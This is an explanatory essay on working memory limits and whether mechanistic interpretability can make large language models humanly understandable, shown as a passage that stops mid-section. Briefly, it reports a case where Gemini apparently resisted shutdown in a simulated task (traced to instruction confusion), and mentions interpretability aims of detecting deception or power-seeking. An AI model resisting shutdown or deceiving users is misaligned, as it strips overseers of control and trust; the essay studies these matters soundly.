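# Human working memory and the interpretability of AI systems

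## Working memory, chunks and the insides of a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that people design the procedure by which a model learns but do not specify what it learns. The field exists for this reason. Mechanistic interpretability, one approach within the field, explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, much as a physiologist explains a reflex by nerves and muscles.

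Most of this work aims at explanations that a person can use, but an adult can keep only a handful of items active in mind at once, while a large model consists of billions of numbers. Dan Mossing, a research scientist at OpenAI, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, "You can never really fully grasp it in a human brain." Heaven's article, "The new biologists", appeared in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue. How far this mismatch prevents understanding depends on how much working memory can actually hold and on what "grasp" means.

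### What a person can hold

Working memory is the small store of information that a person can keep active and use at one time. It holds the carried digit during a sum, or the start of a long sentence until the person reaches the verb.

The best-known estimate of the size of working memory is seven items. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, brought together two kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard a tone and had to say which member of a known set it was. They made almost no errors with a few tones, but made more as the set grew, until adding tones no longer increased the information their answers conveyed. The limit was about 2.5 bits per judgement, where a bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. Since 2 to the power 2.5 is about 5.7, listeners could in effect tell about six tones apart. In the other, people repeated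 lists back and began to fail at around seven items.

Miller suspected that the two numbers were similar by coincidence, because the two limits behave differently. The limit on judgements stays constant when measured in bits, but the limit on lists varies. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits and a binary digit carries one, yet people cannot repeat three times as many binary digits as decimal ones. The limit on lists is instead a roughly constant number of chunks. A chunk is a group of items that memory treats as one unit because the person already knows the pattern. For example, "FBI" is one chunk to most Americans but three letters to someone who doesn't know the abbreviation.

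Later work lowered the estimate. A person repeating a list can silently rehearse it and group neighbouring items without prompting, so a span of seven items may consist of three or four groups. The psychologist Nelson Cowan focused on experiments that block rehearsal and grouping, and in *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010) he estimated that the central store holds three to five meaningful items in young adults, with differences between individuals.

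Counting stored items still leaves out the relations between them. The parts of a mechanism act on one another, so understanding it requires considering them together. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed measuring capacity by the number of related variables that a person must process together. For example, "larger than" relates two things, while a proportion (a is to b as c is to d) relates four.

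Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) then looked for the upper limit in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. If a fertiliser helps a crop more in wet soil than in dry, that is a two-way interaction. If this difference in benefit is larger for wheat than for barley, the interaction is three-way, and if that last difference changes with the season, it is four-way. Nobody can check such an interaction by taking the variables in pairs, so the task can't be split into easier ones.

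The participants were 30 academics used to interpreting such data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study. In each problem, they had to complete a sentence about an interaction between fictitious variables so that it matched graphs of the interaction. The interactions involved two to five variables. The researchers timed the answers and asked participants after each problem how confident they were. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and at five variables the participants did no better than chance. Some said of the harder problems, "I kept losing information." The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is about the most a person can process at once.

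This is one experiment with one kind of display, and its limit applies to unfamiliar variables that people can neither group nor consider one at a time. Two features of the design make the evidence stronger than the study's size suggests. The participants were experienced, so their failure at five variables is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity with graphs. The graphs also accompanied the sentences, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of how the variables interacted, not only in remembering the data. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, warned in its statement on the study that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task that omits some aspects, and so make the wrong decision.

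### What chunking does, and what it leaves alone

Chunking is a large part of how people handle complicated things. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon gave a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner five seconds to look at a position from a real game, then asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. The master correctly placed about 16 pieces after one look at middle-game positions of about 25 pieces, while the amateur placed 8 and the beginner 4. When the experimenters arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared.

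So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon inferred from the timing of his recall that he remembered the pieces in chunks. He put down several pieces in quick succession, paused for a couple of seconds, then put down several more. Each burst seemed to be one chunk, because the pieces in it tended to belong together, such as a castled king and the pawns in front of it, or a piece and its defender. However, the master also recalled somewhat more chunks than the weaker players, which a strictly fixed number of chunks does not predict. Fernand Gobet and Simon (1996) later pooled studies and found that strong players keep a small edge even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns appear there by chance.

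With training, people can use chunking to remember far more digits. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon followed a student who spent more than 230 hours practising repeating digits read out at one per second. His span rose from an ordinary seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner, and he stored groups of three or four digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. Later he combined these first groups into larger ones, but each first group still held only three or four digits. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span dropped back to about six.

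That last result shows that chunking increases how much each unit represents but leaves the number of units about the same. Zhijian Chen and Cowan (2009) found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment. They taught people certain words in pairs until each pair behaved as a unit, then tested recall while the participants repeatedly said "the", which prevents silent rehearsal. People remembered about three units, whether single words or learned pairs.

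Chunking has two drawbacks. The pattern has to be familiar beforehand, which took the runner months and takes a chess master years. People also can't use the relations inside a chunk while they are treating it as a single item. Halford, Wilson and Phillips gave the example of speed. Treating speed as a single quantity leaves one variable to think about instead of two, distance and time, but working out what happens to the speed if the time halves requires unpacking it again. Interpretability researchers face the same tradeoff when they put several parts of a model's computation under one label, as they do with the "supernodes" in attribution graphs, which map which internal features influenced which others on a single prompt. Whether the grouping is worthwhile depends on whether anyone later needs the relations among the grouped parts.

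### What a model is made of

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It consists mostly of numbers called parameters, nearly all of which are set by a learning algorithm. The algorithm runs the model on a great deal of text, compares its predictions with what comes next, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. No engineer decides what a given parameter is for. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, therefore told MIT Technology Review that such models are grown or evolved rather than built.

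Parameters stay fixed once training ends. When the model runs, it uses them to calculate a second set of numbers, the activations, which pass from one layer to the next and vary with the prompt. The smallest unit that calculates activations is a neuron. In a simple design, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a parameter, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero otherwise.

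Early studies suggested that some neurons each stand for one thing. In work described by Barez and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) found that the early layers of a network trained on images responded to edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Karpathy and colleagues (2015) found single neurons in networks trained on text that tracked whether a quotation was open or how long the current line had become. But many neurons respond to a mix of unrelated inputs, so researchers now look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that represents some property of the input or output, and it may be spread over many neurons. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, almost every answer mentioned the bridge, and the model even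 described itself as the bridge. This kind of intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the pattern affects the output.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out part of a computation. Chris Olah and colleagues gave the idea its modern form in 2020 with a research programme that treated networks as understandable algorithms built from features. One well-studied circuit in language models completes repeated phrases. Suppose a text has mentioned "Zelda Marsh" and the word "Zelda" comes up again. One component has already marked each word with the identity of the word before it, so "Marsh" carries the mark "preceded by Zelda". A component in a later layer matches the current word to that mark and raises the probability that "Marsh" comes next. This circuit has two main parts and one relation between them, so a person can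 easily hold it in working memory.

Most of a model is harder to take apart, and superposition is a leading explanation. The term means that a model stores more features than it has neurons, so that single neurons carry several meanings. A small case shows how this can work. Take two neurons and draw their activations as a point on a flat sheet, with one axis for each neuron. Two features could have an axis each. Three features can share the sheet if they point in directions 120 degrees apart, like the arms of a three-bladed propeller:

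- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read how strongly a feature is present, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of the feature's direction, adds the products, and sets negative totals to zero. If only A is present at strength 1, the reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are both −0.5, which become zero. Two neurons can therefore represent all three features correctly, provided that the features appear one at a time. If A and B appear together, each reads 0.5, half of what it should be. Superposition lets a model represent more features than it has neurons, but the features can interfere with each other. This interference is a small problem when features are rare, and most topics are rare in text. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can hold many more features than neurons, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions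 grows far faster than the number of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks that arranged features in this way. Many researchers hypothesize that large models do the same.

The toy case also shows why reading neurons one by one fails. The first neuron is active, positively or negatively, for all three features, so somebody who watched it alone would see no consistent meaning. To recover the features, researchers train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters. Separating the features makes them easier to interpret, but the list has more entries than the model has neurons, and a reader can hold only about four items in working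 memory at once.

### The size of the whole

Heaven writes that a model with 200 billion parameters, printed in 14-point type, would fill about 46 square miles of paper, roughly enough to cover San Francisco.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, compare a much smaller model with what a person can read. In a sense a model's parameters, together with the code that runs them, already are a perfectly faithful explanation of it, since they determine everything it does. The question is whether a human could take that explanation in. A model with 7 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, comes to 56 billion bits. For the reader, Suzuki and Wang take the average speed for English non-fiction, 238 words a minute at 4.6 characters a word, and arrive at about 4 billion bits in a year. The figure comes out if the reader never stops and each character counts as 7 bits, the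 length of a character in the ASCII code:

- 238 × 4.6 × 525,600 minutes ≈ 575 million characters a year
- 575 million × 7 ≈ 4.03 billion bits a year
- 56 billion ÷ 4.03 billion ≈ 13.9 years

At eight hours a day, the task would take almost 42 years. For the 200-billion-parameter model, also at 8 bits, it would take nearly four centuries without sleep. Memorising a model is even less feasible. Suzuki and Wang cite a record of 70,000 digits for reciting pi. That is at most 233,000 bits, or about 1/240,000 of the small model.

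The assumption of 7 bits overestimates how much information a reader takes in, because English is highly predictable. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter carries only about one bit, and at that rate the small model would take close to a hundred years to read. The exact figure matters little, since nobody proposes to understand a model by reading its parameters aloud, but the calculation shows that publishing the parameters does not explain the model to people. Reading speed limits how much a person can get through in a lifetime, whereas Halford's team measured the limit that working memory sets on how much a person can relate at any one moment. Someone who finished the 14 years of reading would still be able to think about only three to five chunks at a time, so any explanation that a person can use must be a summary.

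### Four things "understanding" can mean

The kind of understanding somebody wants determines what the summary has to achieve. People often switch between four kinds when they argue about whether humans can understand AI models.

The most demanding kind of understanding is holding the whole mechanism in mind at once, seeing all the parts and how each affects the others without looking anything up. Working memory limits this directly. Mossing's remark is very plausible if he meant this kind of understanding, but few people understand a car engine or a tax code this way either.

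A more modest aim is to follow the mechanism step by step, with notes. Mathematicians check long proofs this way, and they accept a proof even though no reader can hold all of it in mind at once. With notes, the reader no longer has to remember every step, but following them all still takes time. A standard 7-billion-parameter model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce a single word or part of a word. At one multiplication a second, a person with a pencil would need about 220 years to do the same, and would still not know what any of the steps was for. The steps therefore have to be larger and have to mean something. Each must also have few enough parts to think about at once, since the academics in the 2005 experiment could not relate five variables even with the graphs to consult. If a model's computation splits into steps with two or three interacting parts, a patient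 reader with notes can follow any number of them. The same reader could not follow a step in which a dozen features matter jointly and in no familiar pattern, however good the notes were. A computer could work out the result of that step, but its answer would not show the reader why the features combine as they do.

Some people care less about a model's mechanism than about predicting what it will do. Researchers call an explanation simulatable to the extent that it lets a person forecast the model's output, and they test this by having people make forecasts. A person who has used a chatbot every day for a year may predict its answers well without knowing how it works inside. Someone with a correct account of one circuit may still be unable to predict what the model will do when a hundred others are also active. Forecasts from experience are fragile, however. Anthropic's researchers found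 that Claude used one mechanism to answer that bananas are yellow and a different one to judge the statement "Bananas are yellow" to be true. Such a model can contradict itself across two questions that a person would treat as one, and a user who had seen only its answers to the first would have no warning.

Finally, a person may need to know only enough for one decision. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues investigated claims that the company's model Gemini had prevented people from turning it off in a simulated task. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but after using several interpretability tools they concluded that the model was confused about which of its instructions took priority. When they stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the behaviour went away. They could do this without a map of Gemini because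 they had only two explanations to choose between, and a change to the prompt could distinguish them within minutes. The amount of knowledge needed varies with the decision, however, as does the chance of discovering that it was too little. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release cannot list all the rival explanations in advance, and may learn which one was right only after the release.

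## The view that models break down into parts people can learn

A system with billions of parts can still be understandable if the parts repeat, combine into larger units, and interact only a few at a time. A doctor can explain how blood circulates without following every cell. Some researchers expect that trained models are organised this way and that people can learn the organisation.

Chris Olah is the best-known of these optimists. He led interpretability research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and he made his case at length in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He put his confidence somewhere above 50% and said the size of modern models was the problem that scared him most.

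### Circuits small enough to check

Olah starts with small circuits because it is easy to be wrong about a neural network. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of a network that classifies photographs. A researcher guesses that one layer contains a detector for dogs' heads, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that layer's activations whether a photograph shows a dog's head. The probe may succeed even if the guess is wrong. If the layer instead has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, the probe can combine them to predict a dog's head very well, which gives the researcher good evidence for a false claim.

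A small circuit allows a stricter test, because researchers can read the parameters that connect its neurons and work out mathematically what it computes. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers understood some parts of networks well enough to write the parameters by hand. He compared circuits to the axioms of mathematics. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms directly, but they can trace a disputed claim back to them. Olah hoped that researchers could likewise check claims about large parts of a model against its circuits.

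Olah contrasted his approach with that of researchers who ask whether an explanation improves people's predictions. He asked whether a statement about the network is true and whether evidence could prove it false. A correct account of a circuit could pass that test and still be hard to use, because it could contain far more parts than a reader can relate to one another at once.

It would also cover very little of a model. Olah estimated that the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood by 2021 had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions, and a model with 200 billion is four million times the size of that circuit.

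### One explanation for many circuits

Olah's main reply to the problem of size is that networks contain recurring patterns of connections, which he calls motifs. The term comes from systems biology, where Uri Alon and others used it to make sense of biological networks. One simple motif is the union. For example, a network might detect dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, then have a later neuron that responds to either. The motif works as a chunk because a reader who already knows what a union is needs only the two cases to understand a new one.

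According to Olah, unions save little effort in understanding a network, but a motif called equivariance saves a great deal. It occurs when a network contains several transformed copies of one feature, such as the same detector at different rotations, and the connections between features follow the same transformation. Olah and colleagues reported in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) that networks learn such copies without being designed to.

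A small invented example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that an early layer has four detectors for short curves, which bulge up, right, down or left. A later layer has four detectors for longer curves that bulge in the same directions. Each early detector connects to each later one, which makes 16 parameters:

| | Short, up | Short, right | Short, down | Short, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
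| **Long, up** | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Long, right** | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Long, down** | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Long, left** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front, so anyone who understands how the network detects an upward curve also understands how it detects curves in the other three directions. The table can be replaced by one rule, in which a short curve adds 2 to a long curve that bulges the same way, subtracts 1 from one that bulges the opposite way, and has no effect on one at a right angle.

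The saving grows with the number of copies. Suppose there are 12 directions instead of four, and each detector has one version for light curves on a dark background and another for dark curves on a light one. Each layer then has 24 detectors, with 576 connections between the layers. Suppose also that the strength of a connection depends only on the angle between the two curves and whether their versions match. There are seven possible angles, from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30, and the versions either match or don't, so 14 numbers describe all 576 connections, about 41 times fewer. Olah reported a saving of about 50 times for the real curve-detecting circuits that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues analysed in *Curve Circuits* (2021).

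A reader can use the symmetry rule to recover every number in the table, so this simplification keeps the relations among features that a single label for them would lose. In a trained network the copies are unlikely to match perfectly, so the rule would lose some detail. But the reader still has to relate only two things, the angle and the strength of the connection, well within the limit of about four variables that Halford and his colleagues found.

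But closing a four-million-fold gap would take four 50-fold savings, each on top of the last (50 × 50 × 50 × 50 is 6.25 million). For Olah's argument to work, the circuits must therefore be symmetrical and also form patterns among themselves, and those patterns must probably form further patterns.

### Families, tissues and organs

Language has no obvious counterpart to rotation, but Olah expects language models to contain a looser kind of repetition. In *Interpretability Dreams*, he describes families of features that differ in a few variables. Anthropic's researchers had found neurons that seemed to represent a particular word, or piece of a word, in a particular language. If a model had such a feature for each of 1,000 words in each of 50 languages, it would have 50,000 features, but a person could describe them all with two variables, the word and the language. Olah compares this to a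 large database, which people can understand without reading every entry because they know how the entries are laid out.

Olah also hopes to find larger structures in models that resemble tissues or organs. In some vision networks, the designers had split a layer into separate branches, and similar neurons gathered in the same branch during training. A smaller experiment found signs of the same organisation in a network without branches. If large models have regions of this kind, researchers could use them to decide where to look closely. Olah suggested that researchers worried about manipulation could study the part of a model that handles social reasoning and skip the part that recognises fruit, just as a doctor treating a heart problem does not need to examine the patient's foot.

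Most of these examples come from vision models. Olah says that superposition has made similar structures much harder to find in language models. This is plausible because a model keeps interference low by storing unrelated features in the same neurons, which mixes up the groups a researcher would want to find. Olah expects the structure to appear once researchers can separate the features, but he calls the ideas in his essay extremely speculative. The comparison with organs is also limited. Doctors know from centuries of anatomy that the foot has little to do with the heart, but nobody has an equivalent anatomy of a language model, so a researcher could skip the wrong region and miss the problem.

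Another objection to the comparison with biology is that neuroscience has not explained the brain, despite having had many more researchers and many more years. Olah took this seriously, but he pointed out that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network and read the strength of every connection, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Vision networks also apply the same detector at every position in an image, so they may have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological system. Only this last advantage reduces how much a person has to learn, because the others make a network easier to measure but don't reduce its number of parts.

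### What has changed since 2021

The 50,000-parameter figure is now a less useful measure of progress because researchers count features more often than parameters. In 2021 nobody had a good way to separate features in superposition, but sparse autoencoders later made this possible. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) reported that his company, Anthropic, had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. However, he estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make the 30 million at most about 3% of the total.

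Progress on circuits was slower. Anthropic's researchers could follow how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". A person can easily hold those steps in mind, but Amodei wrote that the researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

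These numbers partly support Olah. Many of the features have meanings that people recognise, including subtle ones such as "genres of music that express discontent". But the numbers also show why his view depends on grouping features into families and larger structures. At ten seconds per label, a full-time worker would take about 40 years to read the labels for all 30 million features, and would still not know how the features interact. Anthropic already uses an AI system to write the labels.

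Amodei has said he wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults in an advanced model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei himself expected a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool later, between 2030 and 2035. Both would fall short of Olah's most ambitious hope, which was to understand everything that happens inside a powerful model.

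### Finding recurring patterns automatically

If models do consist of repeated parts, a program might be able to find them without a researcher inspecting each circuit. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, using methods inspired by human chunking. They hypothesised that patterns which recur in a network's training data produce recurring patterns in its activations. They call these activation patterns chunks, but "activity patterns" is a clearer name because they occur in the network's activity, not in a person's memory.

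The first method suits small networks. The researchers trained one to predict the next letter in sequences where "ABCD" kept appearing. They sorted each neuron's activations into a few numbered levels, which turned the network's state at each moment into a string of digits. A program then looked for strings that often followed one another, merged them into longer units, and repeated the process, much as some programs compress text. With a table of the strings, the researchers could always correctly identify which letter the network was reading in new sequences. They could also control its next prediction by replacing its current state with one recorded at another point in the sequence.

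For large models, Wu and colleagues used a simpler method that starts from a known concept. They ran sentences containing "cheese" through an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and averaged the activations at that word. They kept the neurons whose activations stayed close to the average, and treated any new activity close enough to this pattern as a sign of "cheese". The method could tell "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" apart in every layer, with few errors. It did better than individual features from a sparse autoencoder, although some of that advantage may come from using many neurons, while the comparison used only the most relevant features. When the researchers imposed the cheese pattern on the model, it tended to write about cheese, and they could make it avoid the word by setting the same neurons to zero.

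The same method also found a pattern for something more abstract, a plot in which somebody goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The researchers gave the method 20 short stories with that plot and 13 without it. The resulting pattern then appeared at the ends of sentences in new stories with the plot but not in the control stories.

These experiments show that familiar concepts leave recognisable and causally important traces in a model. They cannot show that most of the model consists of such concepts, because the researchers have to choose a concept before they can average its activity. Olah had warned about this approach in 2021. When he and his colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, they found that about 5% of its last layer dealt with geography. He said he would never have guessed this, and a researcher who searched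 only for expected concepts would probably have missed it.

The third method avoids this problem by not using labels. Wu and colleagues recorded Llama 3's activity on sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma*. For each layer, a program learned 2,000 typical activity patterns, adjusting them until each recorded state closely resembled at least one. Some patterns corresponded to recognisable types of word or punctuation. In the early layers, for example, commas produced patterns similar to one another, and so did adjectives.

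Llama 3 has 32 layers, so the complete dictionary has 64,000 entries for a single novel. Learning that many isn't absurd, since an educated adult knows tens of thousands of words, but people learn words over many years of constant use. A person would also need to know how the patterns interact to produce the model's output, just as a speaker needs grammar as well as vocabulary, and the study leaves this for later work. It tested whether the patterns could detect and change concepts, but not whether learning them helped people understand the model better.

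In the small networks, the number of patterns also grew as the researchers nested the training sequences more deeply, with short words inside longer ones. Each pattern could then cover a longer stretch of activity, so the reader could describe the network's behaviour in fewer units but needed a larger dictionary. Human chunking involves the same trade-off. For a model trained on most of the internet, the dictionary could be very large.

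### Unthinkable thoughts

A model might also use patterns that no amount of study would make familiar. In the 80,000 Hours interview, a listener asked Olah whether people could understand a system much more intelligent than they are. Olah answered by describing an exchange between the mathematician Richard Hamming and another thinker. Hamming had pointed out that dogs can smell odours and hear sounds that people cannot, and argued that evolution may have limited human thinking in the same way, so that "there could be unthinkable thoughts."

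Bret Victor, a designer of computer interfaces, replied in a talk called *Media for Thinking the Unthinkable*. People cannot hear ultrasound, but they know about it because they have built instruments that convert it into something they can perceive. When a microphone is connected to an oscilloscope, which draws a signal as a line on a screen, "you're seeing that sound with your plain old monkey eyes." Victor thought people could build tools that do the same for thoughts. Olah sees interpretability as this kind of tool. Image classifiers were better than he was at telling dog breeds apart, and he noted that studying them had already taught him more about how to do it himself.

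The microscope analogy is weaker than it appears, because a microscope lets people see the parts of a cell but does not reduce the number of parts they have to relate to one another. A larger or clearer picture of each feature is not much help to someone who cannot follow how a dozen features jointly determine an answer.

The oscilloscope is a better example for Victor. It takes thousands of air-pressure readings, which nobody could make sense of as a list, and draws them as a wave. The viewer then has one familiar shape to hold in mind instead of thousands of numbers. But this works only because a musical note has a regular structure. If the microphone picks up static, the screen shows a scribble that the viewer cannot simplify. Similarly, a good display can make a model's computation easier to hold in mind only if the computation has structure to reveal.

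Even when a model has structure, displaying it may not be enough for people to understand it. The academics in Halford's experiment failed at five variables even with graphs to consult. Better tools and longer practice might raise that limit, and Victor's argument makes them reasonable to try, but it doesn't establish how much they would help.

Olah accepted part of Hamming's point, that a sufficiently capable system might have thoughts too alien for people to understand. He said that where this happens is an empirical question. He thought that understanding systems at or somewhat above human level would still be a major gain for safety, even if people could go no further.

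### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state this hope as an explicit conjecture. They imagine two overlapping sets of concepts, those a machine uses and those a person understands. People could learn many of the machine's concepts that they don't yet understand, with effort or a good explanation. "Alien concepts" are those that affect the machine's behaviour but could not be explained in human terms.

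The Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that such concepts are rare or unimportant. Its strong form holds that "everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence" is "human-understandable", provided the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form claims this only for "most important behaviour". Even the strong form does not require anyone to hold the whole explanation in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people as much time as they need, along with concise explanations, memory devices and other tools.

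Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak form a "load-bearing question" for the field. Mechanistic interpretability aims to give people true explanations of how models work, and it cannot succeed, however good its methods become, if most of what matters in a model is beyond human understanding. They say that a convincing argument against the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on. They do not argue that either form is true, but ask others to define the principle more precisely and then prove or refute it.

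Nobody has yet defined an "explanatory complexity class", and the principle's meaning depends on that definition. If the class includes only minds that people are able to understand, the principle is true by definition and gives us no information about future AI systems. If it includes minds of any size, the principle is a strong claim with little evidence. "Most" is also ambiguous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring it by how much of the variation in a model's behaviour people can explain. But an explanation could score very well on that measure and still leave out a rare behaviour that matters more than all the rest, such as deceiving users in unusual circumstances.

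Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that a theory of explanation could be modelled on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can imitate any other computer if it has enough time and memory. But a person can imitate a model by working through its arithmetic by hand without understanding it, so a proof about imitation would not establish the principle. That would require a similar result about understanding, which nobody has proved.

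A model could contain only familiar concepts and still combine too many of them in a single step for a reader to follow. Comparing the two sets of concepts would not reveal this difficulty.

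## The view that a short explanation must leave out what matters

A model could consist entirely of concepts that people know and still have no short description. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make this argument against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They write that researchers in the field want a description of a huge model that is both highly detailed and short enough for a person to work with, ideally using only short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any explanation can be both.

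Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, over a billion times more than a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. So an explanation that a person can use has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the many unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which is where risks often arise. They conclude that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources, and they would rather study a model's high-level representations directly.

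A short explanation implies a small model only if the explanation is complete enough to replace the model. A paragraph about how a library catalogue works is a good explanation of the catalogue, but nobody could find a book with the paragraph alone. File size also overstates how long a complete explanation has to be, because parameters can repeat one another, as they do in the curve detectors.

### Rules that nobody could write

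The idea that large models are hard to describe briefly is older than the essay. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed a network that decides whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding this, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago."

This is good evidence that no short set of rules was easy to find, but weaker evidence that none exists. A trained network may have learned rules that people can recognise once someone points them out, as Olah's experience with dog breeds suggests.

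In particle physics, neural networks outperform the simple rules that people use. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, gives the example of identifying top quarks, which are unstable particles, from what remains after they decay. Physicists traditionally look for signs that theory predicts, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A network that learns from simulated data, with no theory built in, does significantly better. Researchers can extract a few simple measurements from the network, but according to Schwartz the network always does better than those measurements alone, and this margin is "key to its power".

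Schwartz expects the margin to grow as networks do, but he gives no figures for it, and his forecast relies on a rough comparison between the number of parameters in a model and synapses in a brain. He also doubts that symmetry is as important for networks as it is for physicists, since he thinks people value symmetries largely for helping them divide a theory into manageable chunks. The symmetrical detectors that Olah and his colleagues found are evidence against that view, at least for vision.

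In one sense, every network has a short description. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, although after training it contains millions of parameters. Some researchers therefore propose to describe a network by its architecture, training objective and learning algorithm, and to treat everything else as a consequence of these. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks as models of sight, points out that a full description must also include the training data, because the same code produces one network from pictures of dogs and a different one from pictures of road signs. The review asks whether scientists must "carry around the full ImageNet dataset", a huge collection of labelled photographs, to describe how vision works. Even with the code and the data, a reader would have to run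 the training to get the network, and would then face the same millions of parameters.

Neuroscientists may have the same problem with brains. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, ask whether the brain also learns by adjusting huge numbers of connections to fit huge numbers of observations. They note that experimenters have usually assumed instead that they can break a mental function down into a few features that people can interpret.

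### Explanation plus surprise

Suzuki and Wang give a mathematical version of the argument. They prove that the following four conditions cannot all hold:

- The relation between inputs and correct outputs is complex.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation of the model.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the model.

Interpretability has no agreed definition, so Suzuki and Wang use length instead. They assume that people cannot interpret an explanation that is too long to read or remember, so if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either.

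The other three conditions concern faithfulness, performance and complexity. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate, to any precision, the probability that the model gives to every possible answer. Performance is measured by log perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answers higher probability. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, the log perplexity is 3 bits, because 2 to the power 3 is 8. The complexity of an answer is its conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. The product of two long numbers has low complexity, however many digits it has, because a short program can multiply, but a stranger's phone number has high complexity because no short program can derive it from the name.

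With everything in bits and averaged over questions, the theorem is:

*surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the answer*

This holds up to a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

Suppose, for example, that a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to four possible answers to a question. Anyone who knows these probabilities can give the answers the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. Each code is as long as the surprise of its answer, which is 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Given the question, a completely faithful explanation and the code 110, a computer can work out the probabilities, rebuild the list of codes, and find that 110 stands for the third answer. The explanation and the code together act as a program that turns the question into the answer. By definition, no such program can be shorter than the answer's complexity. The logarithmic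 term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation stops and the code starts, and the constant accounts for the decoding program.

If the correct answer to a question is a 1,000-bit string with no pattern, its complexity is about 1,000 bits. A model that guesses at random among all 1,000-bit strings has a surprise of 1,000 bits, and one sentence explains it completely. A much better model gives the correct string a probability of 1/1,024, so its surprise is 10 bits. Its explanation has to supply the other 990 bits, less about 20 for the logarithmic term, so it must be at least about 970 bits long if the constant is small enough to ignore.

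### One answer and a million answers

At 7 bits per character, 970 bits is about 139 characters, or roughly two lines of text, which most people could read easily.

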